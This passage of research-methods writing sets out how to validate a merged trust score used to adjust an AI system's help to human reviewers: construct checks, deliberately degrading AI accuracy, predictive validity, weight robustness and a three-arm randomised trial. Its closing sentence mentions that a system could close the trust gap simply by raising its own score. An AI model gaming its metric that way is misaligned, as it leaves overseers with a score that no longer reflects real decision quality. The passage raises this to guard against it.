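Evaluators should first check that the parts belong together, for example with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists further checks that trust scales often lack, including large enough samples, separate samples for developing and validating the scale, and tests of whether a score means the same thing in different groups. A merged score needs the same checks, because weights chosen to fit one set of reviewers will nearly always fit new reviewers less well.

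The score should also be correct in cases where the truth is known. Evaluators could lower an AI's accuracy by a set amount, let people see the results, and check whether the score detects those who still trust the AI as much as before. Ding and colleagues plan to make this kind of test possible by having software, rather than an observer, record the system's faults.

A merged score should predict something useful, such as how many mistakes a reviewer will accept next month, better than its best single part does. If it doesn't, the office should use that part alone. The conclusions should also hold under reasonable changes to the weights. Ding and colleagues say they could test equal weights on their existing data, but they haven't yet done so.

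A score that controls a live system needs a randomised trial as well. The AI could adjust its help to the merged score in one group and to a single trust question in another, while a third group gets help that doesn't change. Researchers should compare the groups on correct decisions and harmful mistakes rather than the size of the trust gap, because a system can close that gap just by raising its own score.
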